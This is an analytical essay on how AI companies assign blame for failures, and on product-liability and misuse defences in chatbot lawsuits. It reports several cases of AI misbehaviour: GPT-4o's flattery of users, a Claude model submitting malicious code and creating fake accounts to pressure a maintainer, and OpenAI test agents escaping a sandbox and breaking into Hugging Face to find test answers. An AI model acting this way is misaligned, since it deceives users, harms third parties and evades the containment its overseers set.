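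In November, Musk blamed users again. After Grok told people that he was fitter than the basketball player LeBron James, among other compliments, he wrote that adversarial prompting had manipulated it into being absurdly positive about him. Some users probably were trying to make it look ridiculous, but many had only asked it to compare Musk with somebody else, which isn't evidence of adversarial prompting. A TechCrunch reporter got similar flattery by asking it to choose between Musk and professional baseball players. Many of Grok's replies later disappeared from X.

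Around New Year 2026, people on X replied to photographs of women, and sometimes of children, by asking Grok to undress them, and Grok posted the sexualised images. X announced that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it.

A good argument for that position is that people who request sexual images of a child or of a woman who has not consented know what they are doing and deserve punishment. But Grok made these images, so comparing the requests to uploading existing pictures treats X as only a host and leaves out the company that built and ran the image generator.

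The requests did not need to be ingenious, either. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. Failure on that scale results from ordinary use of a product that lacks an effective safeguard. In January X restricted the tool to paying customers, then said it had blocked everyone from using Grok on X to put real people in revealing clothes. Around the same time, Musk wrote that adversarial hacking of Grok's prompts might sometimes produce something unexpected, and that the company would fix any such bug immediately.

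### Companies that blamed themselves or their model

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and users soon complained that it praised almost anything they wrote. The company began withdrawing the update on 28 April. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), it said that it had relied too heavily on short-term feedback from users and that the model had become overly supportive and insincere. In a second post, OpenAI said that some of its expert testers had thought the model's behaviour was slightly off before the release, and it acknowledged that it had been wrong to go ahead.

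OpenAI described its own mistake in using thumbs-up feedback, although it could have attributed the flattery to the users whose approval of flattering answers had helped train the model. Blaming users would have been hard to sustain, though, because no one had tried to cause the flattery, and it reached people who were asking about recipes and homework. The case shows that OpenAI could describe a failure frankly when no adversary was involved, but it doesn't show what the company would have said if there had been one.

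In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, was testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 model when the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute had given the model internet access and run the test with the model's cyber safeguards off. It reported no resulting harm. In *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (October 2026), Anthropic called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty", although it could have blamed the institute by arguing that the test conditions were nothing like normal use.

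AISI's follow-up supports a criticism of the model. When the institute replayed the scenario, Mythos 5 did not attack less often after being told that its target was a real person with no connection to the test. Newer Claude models did attack less. Even so, "dishonesty" describes a fault of character. It is a harsh word for a company to use about its own product, but it makes the model the wrongdoer and leaves out who trained it.

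### How far these cases go

These companies made news, and people who study language remember statements like "an exploit, not a feature" because they are striking. Examples chosen this way cannot show how often companies blame users, or whether they do so more often than the facts justify. They also leave out failures that companies fixed without comment, and arguments that lawyers write for judges, such as OpenAI's court filings. To measure general practice, a researcher would have to take every incident in a fixed period from an existing database, find whatever the company said about each one, and have people who did not know the hypothesis classify the wording.

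Microsoft, Meta and X all blamed users or testers for failures, but they also changed their products. The changes followed bad publicity, so they do not prove that the companies would have acted without it. Companies also do not always describe a failure consistently. xAI and its owner gave different causes for the same event in the same week. Timing may explain part of this, since a spokesperson or chief executive often replies before engineers have finished looking, and can say "someone manipulated it" without an investigation.

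### An attack with no adversarial user

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could find and exploit software vulnerabilities. It ran them as agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, in a sandbox meant to keep them off the internet. The agents got out of the sandbox and, between 11 and 13 July, broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, because they had inferred that it might hold the answers to the test.

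No outsider had prompted the models. OpenAI had trained them, deployed them and set the task, so it was the developer, deployer and user. It had also switched off safeguards that its public products have. This was reasonable, because a test shows little about what a model can do if the model refuses to take part. But OpenAI could not give the usual explanation that someone had jailbroken the models, and the only possible misuser was OpenAI itself or the agents.

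OpenAI (2026) titled its first public statement *OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation*. The title presents OpenAI as a partner in the response and mentions no attacker. OpenAI is more direct in the text, where it discloses that its models were behind the intrusion and had run with reduced refusals. "The models" are the subject of nearly every sentence about the break-in, and OpenAI writes that they were "hyperfocused" on solving the test and went to "extreme lengths" to do so. It uses "we" mostly when describing how it investigates, repairs and discloses, though it also writes that "we" run such tests without the usual filters.

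Much of this grammar follows from the facts. The agents did find the route out of the sandbox, and no employee told them to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI's later technical report calls their actions "unintended", which nobody seems to dispute. But blame also depends on what the company knew beforehand, and the same report contains a good deal about that:

- Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent taking part in an improvised message board that the agents had set up, and saw instances of forbidden internet access.
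- On 27 June, a security alert led staff to a test run in which agents were using the message board. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run.
- On 4 July, the agents' activity made the internal service that hosted the message board unavailable. OpenAI found signs of a serious compromise, took the service offline and made repairs.
- On 7 July, OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests. Agents reached the internet again the next day.

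According to the report, the leaders responsible for handling incidents had not grasped the significance of the agents' communication, and in hindsight some of the early signals could have prompted an earlier response. The agents exploited a previously unknown vulnerability, so OpenAI could not have predicted their exact route, but it had already seen agents get past the restrictions on internet access. OpenAI's own account therefore supports a stronger criticism than the word "unintended" does.

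OpenAI disabled the unreleased model that had done most of the damage and restricted access to it. It tightened controls on its research systems, which slowed its work somewhat, and promised better containment, monitoring and training. OpenAI also reported that the protections in its public products would have detected the attack as unsafe. This is reassuring about ChatGPT, but it also means that OpenAI already had a tool that could have flagged the attack and was not using it where its most dangerous models were running.

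### "Rogue"

The word "rogue" came from other people, not from OpenAI's July statement. After agents used an account on Modal, a company that runs customers' code on its machines, Modal's technology chief told Reuters that a customer had left an access point open to anyone on the internet. "This was used by the rogue agent," he said, in a passage that Willison reproduced, and he added that the agent had not compromised Modal's own platform. He was trying to clear Modal, which seems fair, but his description leaves out OpenAI, so only a careless customer and a rogue agent appear to be at fault.

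Banks have long found the word "rogue" useful because it describes somebody who has broken away from the group and acts alone. After Nick Leeson's unauthorised trades ruined Barings in 1995, people called him a rogue trader, although the official inquiry also found serious failures by the managers responsible for supervising him. Leeson hid his losses from his employer for his own reasons, whereas OpenAI's agents were trying to complete the task the company had given them. They broke its rules in the process, but on OpenAI's own account the problem was closer to excessive persistence than to the rebellion that "rogue" suggests.

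Security specialists objected to the word early on and drew attention back to decisions that people had made. Truesec, a security firm, questioned the story of dangerous rogue agents because OpenAI seemed to have let its agent work on a hacking problem for days without human supervision. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* drew lessons that would also apply to a human intruder, such as isolating any system that runs code and monitoring credentials. It treated only the attacker's speed and autonomy as new.

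On 16 November 2026 California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public* (Wells, 2026) quotes him at his press conference: "I reject the notion that we can pass off the blame to machines." He had just accused OpenAI of building dangerous models, testing them without adequate monitoring, and failing to keep them contained, beginning each sentence with the company's name. He concluded that "OpenAI is responsible".

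The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* says that news reports and OpenAI's "self-serving statements" had evoked fantasies of "rogue" AI, but that the attack was "entirely foreseeable". It first says that agents running on OpenAI's models "launched a cyberattack", then in the next sentence calls the event "OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face". Later it describes the agents as "misusing third parties' resources", which puts them in the role normally given to a bad user.

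The phrase "OpenAI's attack" overcorrects if it implies that the company wanted to break into Hugging Face. It is much easier to defend as a claim about who had to prevent the attack, since only OpenAI could have stopped the test. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI had admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, too many for the company to plausibly call the escape a freak event. A court has yet to test these allegations, and at least one needs qualifying. The complaint says OpenAI claimed to have learned of its loss of control from Hugging Face, but OpenAI's technical report says that its own staff noticed suspicious activity on 19 July and informed Hugging Face the next day. By then, Hugging Face had already detected the intrusion and announced it publicly. Johnson (2026) asked OpenAI for comment for *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking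 spree*, but the article carried no reply. OpenAI did tell the Journal that it had improved safety since the summer.

Other officials also described the developer as the one who acted, sometimes inaccurately. *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, the Pennsylvania Attorney General's announcement of a joint demand by 15 states, says that OpenAI "released" an experimental model in July. OpenAI says the model was an internal prototype it never meant to release. Readers of the announcement could easily conclude that the company had put the model on sale.

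Blame that people first assign to an AI can shift to the victim, as it did among Nguyen and colleagues' mock jurors. Here the victim was Hugging Face, which had not asked to take part in the test.

But people can also blame an AI system's maker by describing the system as acting on its own. Four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in November 2026. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* says that AI systems are "already autonomously breaking the law and causing harm" and that the companies are at fault for building things they cannot control. Talk of rogue agents excuses a developer only if the listener assumes that a company stops being responsible for a system once it loses control of it. The law has not settled that point, and Anthropic warned in September 2026 that liability for autonomous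 AI remained an open question, according to Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit*.

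## Can a company defend itself in court by pointing to misuse?

A company can point to misuse in its defence, but the defence is narrower than the word "misuse" suggests. In most American courts, misuse fully excuses a product's maker only if the maker could not reasonably have foreseen it, and AI developers have told the public for years that some people will get past their safeguards. Courts have barely begun to apply such rules to chatbots. Moen (2026), in *ai chatbot lawsuits*, reviewed the dockets and found that by 25 October 2026 no court had held a chatbot company liable for a death or an injury. Only one court had issued a substantive ruling in such a case, and that ruling did not concern misuse.

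### What an injured person has to prove

Product liability in the United States is mostly state law, and it deals mainly with physical injury and damaged property. To extend the email story to physical injury, suppose the man learned from his former partner's emails where she had moved, went there and broke her arm. She can sue him, but he has little money, so she also sues the company that developed the chatbot.

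The plaintiff could claim that the chatbot had a design defect, meaning a fault in the product's plan that every copy shares. The Supreme Court of California set out two ways to prove this in *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978). She could show that the chatbot was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when someone used it in an intended or reasonably foreseeable way. Or she could show that the design caused her injury, and the developer would then have to prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks. She would probably prefer the second route, because most people have no settled idea of how hard it should be to talk a chatbot out of a refusal. Courts in many other states would expect her to identify a reasonable alternative design, such as a filter that checks answers for instructions on entering other people's accounts.

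Failure to warn is a separate claim, which applies when a maker knew or should have known about a danger and did not disclose it. This claim would not help her much, since the man knew what he was doing and a warning to users would not have reached her. It would be much stronger for the curious user who received a poisonous home remedy.

Both are strict liability claims, which means they can succeed without proof that anyone was careless. To win a negligence claim, she would have to prove that the developer owed her a duty of care, that it was less careful than a reasonable company would have been, and that its carelessness helped cause her injury. A developer that had never tested whether simple rewording could get past its model's refusals would be vulnerable to such a claim.

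The developer might first object that a chatbot is not a product. *Are Apps Products?* (Sanchez, 2026) found that trial courts disagree about whether apps count as products, and that no higher authority has told them how to decide. In a large group of cases about teenagers and social media, one court tried to simplify the question by judging particular functions of an app instead of the whole app. If the woman lost this argument, she could still sue for negligence, but she would have to show that the company had been careless.

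### When misuse is a defence

California's standard jury instruction on misuse requires the company to prove that somebody misused the product in a way "so highly extraordinary that it was not reasonably foreseeable", and that the misuse should therefore be considered the only cause of the harm. Proving that the use was wrong, dangerous or against the product's instructions is not enough.

Lawsuits over cars did much to establish that makers must plan for conduct they do not intend. In *Larsen v. General Motors* (1968), the company argued that it had no duty to design its cars for collisions because colliding is not a car's intended use. A federal appeals court disagreed, since collisions are common and a carmaker can foresee them. In *LeBouef v. Goodyear* (1980), a drunk driver was travelling at more than 100 miles an hour in a Ford when a tyre failed. Another appeals court still held Ford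 liable for not warning that the tyres it sold with the car were unsafe at such speeds, because the company could have predicted that somebody would drive a sporty car that fast.

A company can also argue that a later act, often a deliberate crime, broke the connection between its conduct and the injury. Lawyers call such an act a superseding cause. After terrorists bombed the World Trade Center in 1993, the building's owner sued several fertiliser makers, arguing that they could have made their products harder to turn into explosives. In *Port Authority v. Arcadian* (1999), an appeals court rejected the claim because the makers could not reasonably have foreseen the bombing. An AI developer would cite this case if one of its users committed a terrible crime.

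The misuse defense is weaker when the crime is exactly what a precaution was meant to stop. A landlord who leaves the lock on a building's front door broken is still responsible when a burglar walks in, because the lock is there to keep burglars out. Similarly, a woman injured by a former partner who got past a chatbot's refusal could argue that the refusal was meant to stop people like him. The developer could reply that even a working lock doesn't stop every burglar. Both would be right, and the outcome might depend on whether he needed two minutes or a week to get past the refusal.

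Pointing to misuse is most likely to help a company by reducing the damages it owes. California and most other states let a jury assign percentages of fault, and California has applied this to strict product liability since *Daly v. General Motors* (1978). Suppose the jury finds the man 70% at fault and the developer 30%, and values the woman's losses at $200,000 for medical costs and lost earnings and $300,000 for pain and distress. Under California's rules, if the man cannot pay, the developer could owe the whole $200,000 but only 30% of the $300,000, for a total of $290,000 instead of $500,000.

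If the injured person misused the product, the jury can reduce the award by that person's share of fault. Misuse therefore matters more when users harm themselves than when they harm other people, although many people would blame the distressed user less than the man who broke his former partner's arm.

### *Raine v. OpenAI*

Adam Raine, the sixteen-year-old who confided in ChatGPT, started using it for schoolwork in September 2024. He died by suicide in April 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco that August.

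The Raines' amended complaint, Edelson PC's *Matthew Raine and Maria Raine v. OpenAI, Inc*, makes seven claims. Four are for defective design and failure to warn, each under both strict liability and negligence, and a fifth is for violating California's unfair competition law. The other two are a wrongful death claim, which seeks compensation for the family, and a survival action, which lets the Raines pursue claims their son could have brought himself.

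The parents allege that OpenAI deliberately weakened its safeguards. According to them, ChatGPT originally refused to discuss self-harm. In May 2024, five days before releasing the GPT-4o model, OpenAI told it to give users who raised the subject a space to "feel heard and understood" and not to leave the conversation, but not to encourage or enable self-harm. In February 2025, the company removed self-harm from its list of disallowed content and told the model to take extra care. The parents say that their son went from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day by April, and that OpenAI's own systems were tracking his decline.

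There is a respectable argument for OpenAI's change, because a flat refusal can leave a person in distress with nobody to talk to. But the old rule also helps the parents argue that the design was defective. A plaintiff making that claim often has to imagine a safer version of the product and persuade a jury that it would have been practical, whereas the Raines can point to a rule that, by their account, OpenAI used and then removed.

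They also describe the death as "the predictable result of deliberate design choices" and not an "unforeseen edge case". Here they are anticipating the misuse defence, which fails if the company could have foreseen what happened.

OpenAI answered on 25 November 2025. According to Tangermann's *OpenAI Says Boy's Death Was His Own Fault for Using ChatGPT Wrong*, the company argued that the death, if it could be said to have a cause, was caused in whole or in part by the teenager's own "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of the chatbot.

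The five terms overlap, but they depend on different standards:

- "Unauthorized" use is use that breaks OpenAI's terms.
- "Unintended" use departs from the purpose OpenAI had for the product.
- "Misuse" and "improper use" could refer to either of these, or to ordinary ideas of right and wrong.
- "Unforeseeable" use is use that OpenAI could not reasonably have expected, which is what a complete misuse defence requires in California.

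OpenAI could prove every other item on its list and still lose on this defence if Adam Raine's use was foreseeable. The phrase "in whole or in part" covers that possibility, since a jury that found him partly at fault could reduce what the company owed. A defendant in California can forfeit a defence by leaving it out of its answer, so lawyers tend to include everything that might apply, and the list may not reflect what OpenAI's executives believed about Raine. But the lawyers could have chosen not to name a dead teenager as the cause, and the criticism was predictable. One corporate lawyer whom Tangermann quotes thought part of the job was knowing when not to make a legal claim because of how the public would react.

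OpenAI said that the teenager had broken its terms in several ways. It said he was under 18 and had discussed suicide and self-harm, which its policies prohibited, and it cited its ban on bypassing its protective measures. PC Gamer's *OpenAI says teen's misuse of ChatGPT is to blame for his suicide* called it hard to believe that OpenAI would rest any part of its defence on terms of service.

The terms give OpenAI less legal protection than they seem to. American courts generally don't let a seller use a contract to escape product liability for physical injury, and a minor can usually cancel a contract anyway. The terms can serve as evidence that OpenAI gave a warning, or that the user knew he was breaking a rule, but they don't show that his conduct was a surprise, since a company that bans a use has plainly thought of it. The age limit doesn't show surprise either, because teenagers were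 an obvious part of ChatGPT's audience. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that OpenAI itself rated the app for ages 12 or 13 and over.

OpenAI's argument about causation has more substance. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reported OpenAI's claims that Adam Raine had shown signs of serious risk, including recurring suicidal thoughts, for several years before he used ChatGPT, and that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. A jury could reasonably give weight to both points. But OpenAI could still be liable even if Raine was already at risk, because in California a company's conduct has to be only a substantial factor in the harm, not the sole cause. The 100 messages are evidence that a safeguard was working, but also that the system had repeatedly detected a conversation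 about suicide and then continued it.

OpenAI can also find some support in older law for arguing that it had no duty. In *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), the Supreme Court of California decided that pastors who had counselled a suicidal young man had no legal duty to send him to a professional. So a person who foresees a danger does not always have a legal duty to prevent it. The Raines can answer that the pastors did not design and sell a product.

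OpenAI also relied on Section 230, a 1996 federal law that protects online services from liability for what other people post. If it applied, it could end the case without the court considering whether the harm was foreseeable. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Behind the Curtain*, think AI companies probably cannot use it, because the law does not cover material a platform creates itself. That seems the better reading for a chatbot, because no other user writes its answers.

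Jay Edelson, the family's lead lawyer, called the company's response "disturbing". He said it ignored the evidence that OpenAI had rushed GPT-4o to market and twice changed its instructions on self-harm, and that it didn't explain the last hours of Adam Raine's life. His best argument on misuse is that OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act". If the allegations are accurate, OpenAI prohibited users from bringing up self-harm but instructed the model to keep talking when they did.

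The two sides also draw opposite conclusions from his getting past some of ChatGPT's warnings. OpenAI says that bypassing a safeguard breaches its terms. His parents say he did it easily, which suggests a defect. "Jailbreak" would be a strange word for what they describe, but OpenAI's terms apply equally to a distressed child and a determined attacker.

No jury has heard these arguments. On 30 January 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy ordered the case to proceed together with about a dozen others against OpenAI. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) reported that one of the plaintiffs' lawyers had objected. The judge also paused the cases until a trial judge took over, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026) officially titles the group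 "ChatGPT Product Liability Cases". The title does not decide whether ChatGPT is a product, though it sounds like a victory for the families.

More families have joined since, including the father of Mathias Habib, a fifteen-year-old from Lebanon. The father's suit is one of four that the same advocacy group filed in October 2026. When KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths* appeared on 1 December, the families were still waiting to learn whether OpenAI could be held legally responsible.

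### Does honesty about bypasses count against a developer?

A careful developer bans harmful uses, hires people to attack its safeguards and publishes what they find. This is evidence both that the developer took care and that it knew bypasses would happen. VandeHei and Allen write that product liability depends on the words "foreseeable" and "knew", and conclude that "candor is good for safety but terrible for litigation". They expect companies' lawyers to push for blander warnings.

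The case of the woman with the broken arm can show how much a record matters. Suppose the developer had neither tested its chatbot for bypasses nor warned anyone about them. It tells the jury it never imagined someone would reword a question to get into another person's email. She doesn't have to prove that it did, because the jury must decide what a reasonable developer would have foreseen. She can show the jury press reports about ChatGPT jailbreaks from December 2022 and call an expert to testify that every competent developer tests for rewording. The developer would probably lose on foreseeability, and its failure to test would become her best evidence of negligence.

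Now suppose the developer had tested the model before release, and its staff had obtained instructions for entering someone else's account in 40 of 100 attempts. The developer might then retrain the model and add a filter, reducing the figure to 3 in 100, and publish both results. Or it might publish the first result and release the model unchanged to keep up with a competitor.

| What the jury has to decide | Never tested | Tested, fixed most of it and published | Tested, published and fixed nothing |
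|---|---|---|---|
| Could the developer have foreseen the bypass? | Probably, from what was publicly known | Yes, its own results show it | Yes, its own results show it |
| Did it take reasonable care? | Hard to argue, since it never looked | Its best case, though she can ask why 3 in 100 remained | Very hard to argue |
| Should it pay extra damages as a punishment? | Perhaps, if it avoided testing so as not to know | Unlikely | A serious risk |

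The record deprives the developer of an argument it was already likely to lose. What the developer did after learning of the weakness matters more. Care is not formally a defence to a strict liability claim, but a jury weighing the design's risks against its benefits would still want to know that the filter had stopped most attempts. VandeHei and Allen say companies' lawyers will argue much the same thing, that the companies spoke openly about dangers and worked to reduce them.

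Being open about a weakness can hurt a company's defense. A published test result saves the injured person the expense of proving foreseeability and gives the jury a date on which the company knew of the weakness. This could matter a lot if the weakness was obscure, because an expert might not be able to show that other developers would have found it. A company that had discovered a very unusual bypass by itself, and could not fix it, would be safer in court if nobody had written it down.

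American law has faced a similar conflict. A company that repairs its product after an accident might worry that the repair will look like an admission. Federal rules of evidence therefore generally stop injured people from using such repairs to prove that the product was defective, although California's courts have allowed this in strict liability cases since *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974). There is no comparable general protection for safety tests run before an accident, and there is good reason to hesitate before creating one, because internal tests are often the only way for an injured person to find out what the company knew.

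Honesty is also much more useful when a company is sued for misleading the public. In October 2026 the attorneys general of eight states sued OpenAI, mainly alleging that it had falsely claimed its products were safe. Florida had sued over similar concerns in June. According to Bernard and Hendrix, the states point out in the October complaints that some of the company's safeguards are easy to get around. Misuse is a poor defense against such a claim, because the states only have to show that OpenAI misled people, not that a user behaved well. A company that had published how often its safeguards failed would be in a far better position than one that had called them reliable. A general counsel who removes every frank sentence from a safety report may therefore reduce the risk from injured users' lawsuits but increase the risk from suits by the states.

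### What the courts have decided

The one substantive ruling came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued in October 2024 after the death of her fourteen-year-old son, who had become attached to characters on Character.AI, an app for conversations with invented personalities. In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, allowed most of her claims to go ahead. At that stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true and decides whether they would amount to a valid claim.

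Judge Conway treated the app as a product for claims about defects in the app, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. The alleged defects included a lack of age checks and of tools for reporting problems. Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* (2025) quotes her finding that, on the facts alleged, releasing Character.AI to the public had "created a foreseeable risk of harm" that the defendants could control. She was not prepared, at that point, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech under the First Amendment, a ruling that would have given the companies a strong defence.

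The ruling makes a misuse defence harder in one respect, since a company that created a foreseeable risk will struggle to call the result extraordinary. But the defendants had mainly argued about free speech and whether the app was a product, so the judge did not have to decide what would follow if a user had broken the rules. According to his mother, the boy had used the app much as its makers offered it. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* (2025), a post on Eric Goldman's blog, warned that early victories of this kind might be giving plaintiffs false hope about how such cases end.

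Garcia and the companies settled this case in January 2026, and she formally dropped it on 15 October, three days after Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy. Moen found that hers was one of several settlements with families, and that the speech question had never been fully answered. The question of misuse has not been fully answered either. Settlements can compensate a family years earlier than a trial would, but they set no precedent for later courts.

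OpenAI faces other suits in which the user hurt somebody else. A woman whose husband died in the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University says ChatGPT helped the gunman plan it. In September 2026 OpenAI asked a federal court to dismiss her suit, arguing that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The company has also invoked the First Amendment, which the widow says does not protect it, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

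OpenAI's argument there depends on how precisely a company has to foresee the harm. OpenAI may well not have foreseen that this man would attack this university. But Ford did not have to foresee the particular drunk driver; it was enough that somebody was likely to drive that way. The widow will want the court to consider whether OpenAI could foresee that some users would plan violence, while OpenAI will want the question limited to this man's plan. Courts have some freedom to choose between these descriptions, and their choice can decide the case.

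How far a company can rely on a user's misuse depends partly on who was hurt, as two suits over the same crime show. In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself, after ChatGPT allegedly confirmed his belief that she was spying on him. The executor of Adams's estate sued OpenAI in a California court, and Soelberg's estate is suing in federal court. OpenAI failed to stop the federal case, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. If both cases reach a jury, OpenAI can ask it to reduce the award to Soelberg's estate because of what he did. The award to Adams's estate can't be reduced for any fault of hers, because she didn't misuse anything.

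A plaintiff can also cite misuse as a reason to hold the company liable. In Edelson PC's *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), a woman says that her former boyfriend used ChatGPT to harass her while it reinforced his delusions about her. Her first claim is negligent entrustment, an old rule that holds people liable for giving a dangerous thing to someone they know, or should know, is likely to misuse it. The usual example is lending a car to a drunk friend. The friend's bad driving does not excuse the lender, who should have expected it.

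That claim fits a chatbot company better than it fits most manufacturers, because OpenAI can monitor an account and close it, while a firm that sells a kitchen knife has no further contact with the buyer. In April 2026 a San Francisco judge, Harold Kahn, ordered OpenAI to keep the man's account suspended until a further hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). An emergency order of this sort gives the company the task of prevention without deciding who is liable or how much of the blame belongs to the man.

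Nobody knows how juries will divide fault between AI companies and their users. *California Cases to Watch in 2026* quotes a lawyer named Yaghoubtil, who said that this type of litigation was untested and that he was particularly interested in where juries would draw the line. In a study by Nguyen and colleagues, mock jurors sometimes shifted fault from the AI to the user or the victim, which ought to worry plaintiffs. But those mock jurors had not spent weeks reading a company's internal messages, as jurors in a real trial might.

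### Rules being written

The European Union has decided several questions that American courts are still arguing about. Its new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, the deadline for member states to put it into national law. Older products stay under the 1985 rules. The new directive expressly treats software as a product, and its definition of damage includes medically recognised harm to a person's mental health.

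A product is defective under the directive if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, and a court must take reasonably foreseeable use into account. The directive's introductory text says this includes misuse that is not unreasonable in the circumstances, such as the behaviour of children. It also says that warnings alone cannot make a defective product safe. As under the EU AI Act, calling something foreseeable misuse therefore adds to what the maker must do.

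The directive would help the woman with the broken arm even more than it would help the teenager. If a defect and another person's act together cause an injury, the other person's role does not reduce what the maker owes the victim. The introductory text gives the example of someone who exploits a security vulnerability. So a developer could not tell her to collect 70% of her compensation from her former partner, though it could try to recover some of the money from him later. The developer's usage policy would not help it either, because a contract cannot limit what the maker owes an injured person. But if the injured person was at fault, a court may reduce the compensation or refuse it entirely.

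She would still have to show that the chatbot was defective, and a single successful jailbreak might not be enough. The directive also does not count information itself as a product, so a developer could argue that its chatbot's instructions were only information, much as Character.AI's makers argued that its output was speech. But a court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence, and can presume that the product was defective if the company refuses, so a developer that withheld its test results could be worse off than one that handed them over.

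In the United States, Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would classify AI systems as products and let people sue their developers under federal law, which would remove the uncertainty that Sanchez describes.

As introduced in 2026, Illinois bill SB 3444 would instead protect the developer of a very advanced model from liability for "critical harms", such as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people. The protection would apply only if the developer had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly and had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. OpenAI supported the bill and Anthropic opposed it.

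The bill would remove much of the legal penalty for candour, since publishing would become part of a developer's defence instead of giving evidence to the other side. That is a real benefit, but the bill would also excuse ordinary carelessness in the cases where the most people are hurt, and a developer could qualify by describing its precautions without showing that they worked. The threshold is so high that the bill would not affect suits like the Raines'. Arguments over the bill's protection would probably centre on recklessness, which usually means ignoring a serious risk that one knows about. A developer that had published a report describing a dangerous bypass, and had done nothing about it, might lose that protection because of the report.

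*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) considers crimes that AI agents might organise by hiring people online. It recommends new offences for users who knowingly bypass an agent's safeguards, and criminal liability for developers, without proof of intent, for some harms to the public. A court could then convict the user for the bypass, and prosecutors could still pursue the developer.

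## Is prompting a model past its safeguards hacking?

In February 2024 OpenAI told a federal court in New York that The New York Times had "paid someone to hack OpenAI's products". The newspaper had sued two months earlier, accusing OpenAI and Microsoft of copying millions of its articles to build their AI systems. Its evidence included Exhibit J, more than 100 pages of examples in which OpenAI's model repeated Times articles almost word for word.

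*OpenAI moves to dismiss New York Times suit*, from Chat GPT Is Eating the World, reproduces OpenAI's accusation at length. OpenAI said that the results took tens of thousands of attempts, and that whoever obtained them had exploited a bug, used "deceptive prompts" that broke the terms of use, and given the model parts of the articles they wanted it to output. The company added, "Normal people do not use OpenAI's products in this way."

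OpenAI did not accuse the Times of breaking a hacking law. It asked the judge to dismiss some of the newspaper's claims on other grounds, including that part of the copying had happened too long ago and that the Times had not shown OpenAI knew about particular infringements by users. None of these arguments required anyone to have hacked anything. The word "hacked" appeared in the opening paragraphs, where lawyers try to shape how a judge sees the dispute.

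Seven weeks earlier, OpenAI had called the same behaviour a "rare bug", according to Metz (2024), in *OpenAI accuses New York Times of ‘not telling the full story’*. In its February motion, OpenAI referred to both a bug and a hack, so it was still conceding that its product had a weakness, which it had promised to address.

The Times replied that it had prompted the model with the first few words or sentences of its own articles, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Refutes OpenAI’s Claim of Hacking ChatGPT Prompts* (2024). In Axios' *OpenAI says NYT "hacked" ChatGPT to produce allegedly infringing results*, the newspaper's lead lawyer, Ian Crosby, said that what OpenAI "bizarrely mischaracterizes as 'hacking'" was simply a search for evidence of copying. Both sides could be right about the facts, since typing the first sentence of an article is easy but hardly anyone would do it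 tens of thousands of times.

### Who made the copy?

The word "hack" mattered because copyright law treats the person who makes an unlawful copy differently from a company that only helps. The copies look like OpenAI's doing if ChatGPT reproduces articles for anyone who asks, but like the attacker's doing if it reproduces them only under attack.

The effort that went into Exhibit J is relevant to how often ordinary readers get Times articles from ChatGPT, and so to whether the newspaper loses subscribers to the chatbot. It is much less relevant to whether the model had memorised the articles. A deceptive prompt cannot supply sentences that the user did not type, so a long word-for-word continuation must have another source. OpenAI pointed out that nearly all the passages already appeared on several public websites. That may explain where the model learned them, but not why OpenAI would be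 free to copy them. The Times also objects to OpenAI's copying during training, before any user had typed a prompt.

In April 2025 Judge Sidney Stein allowed the newspaper's main claims to proceed, along with a claim of contributory infringement, which means helping someone else infringe. IPWatchdog's *New York Judge Keeps Key Aspects of Suit Against OpenAI Alive* (2025) quotes him relying on Exhibit J and on allegations of "widely publicized" infringement by users. At that early stage he did not have to decide how representative the examples were.

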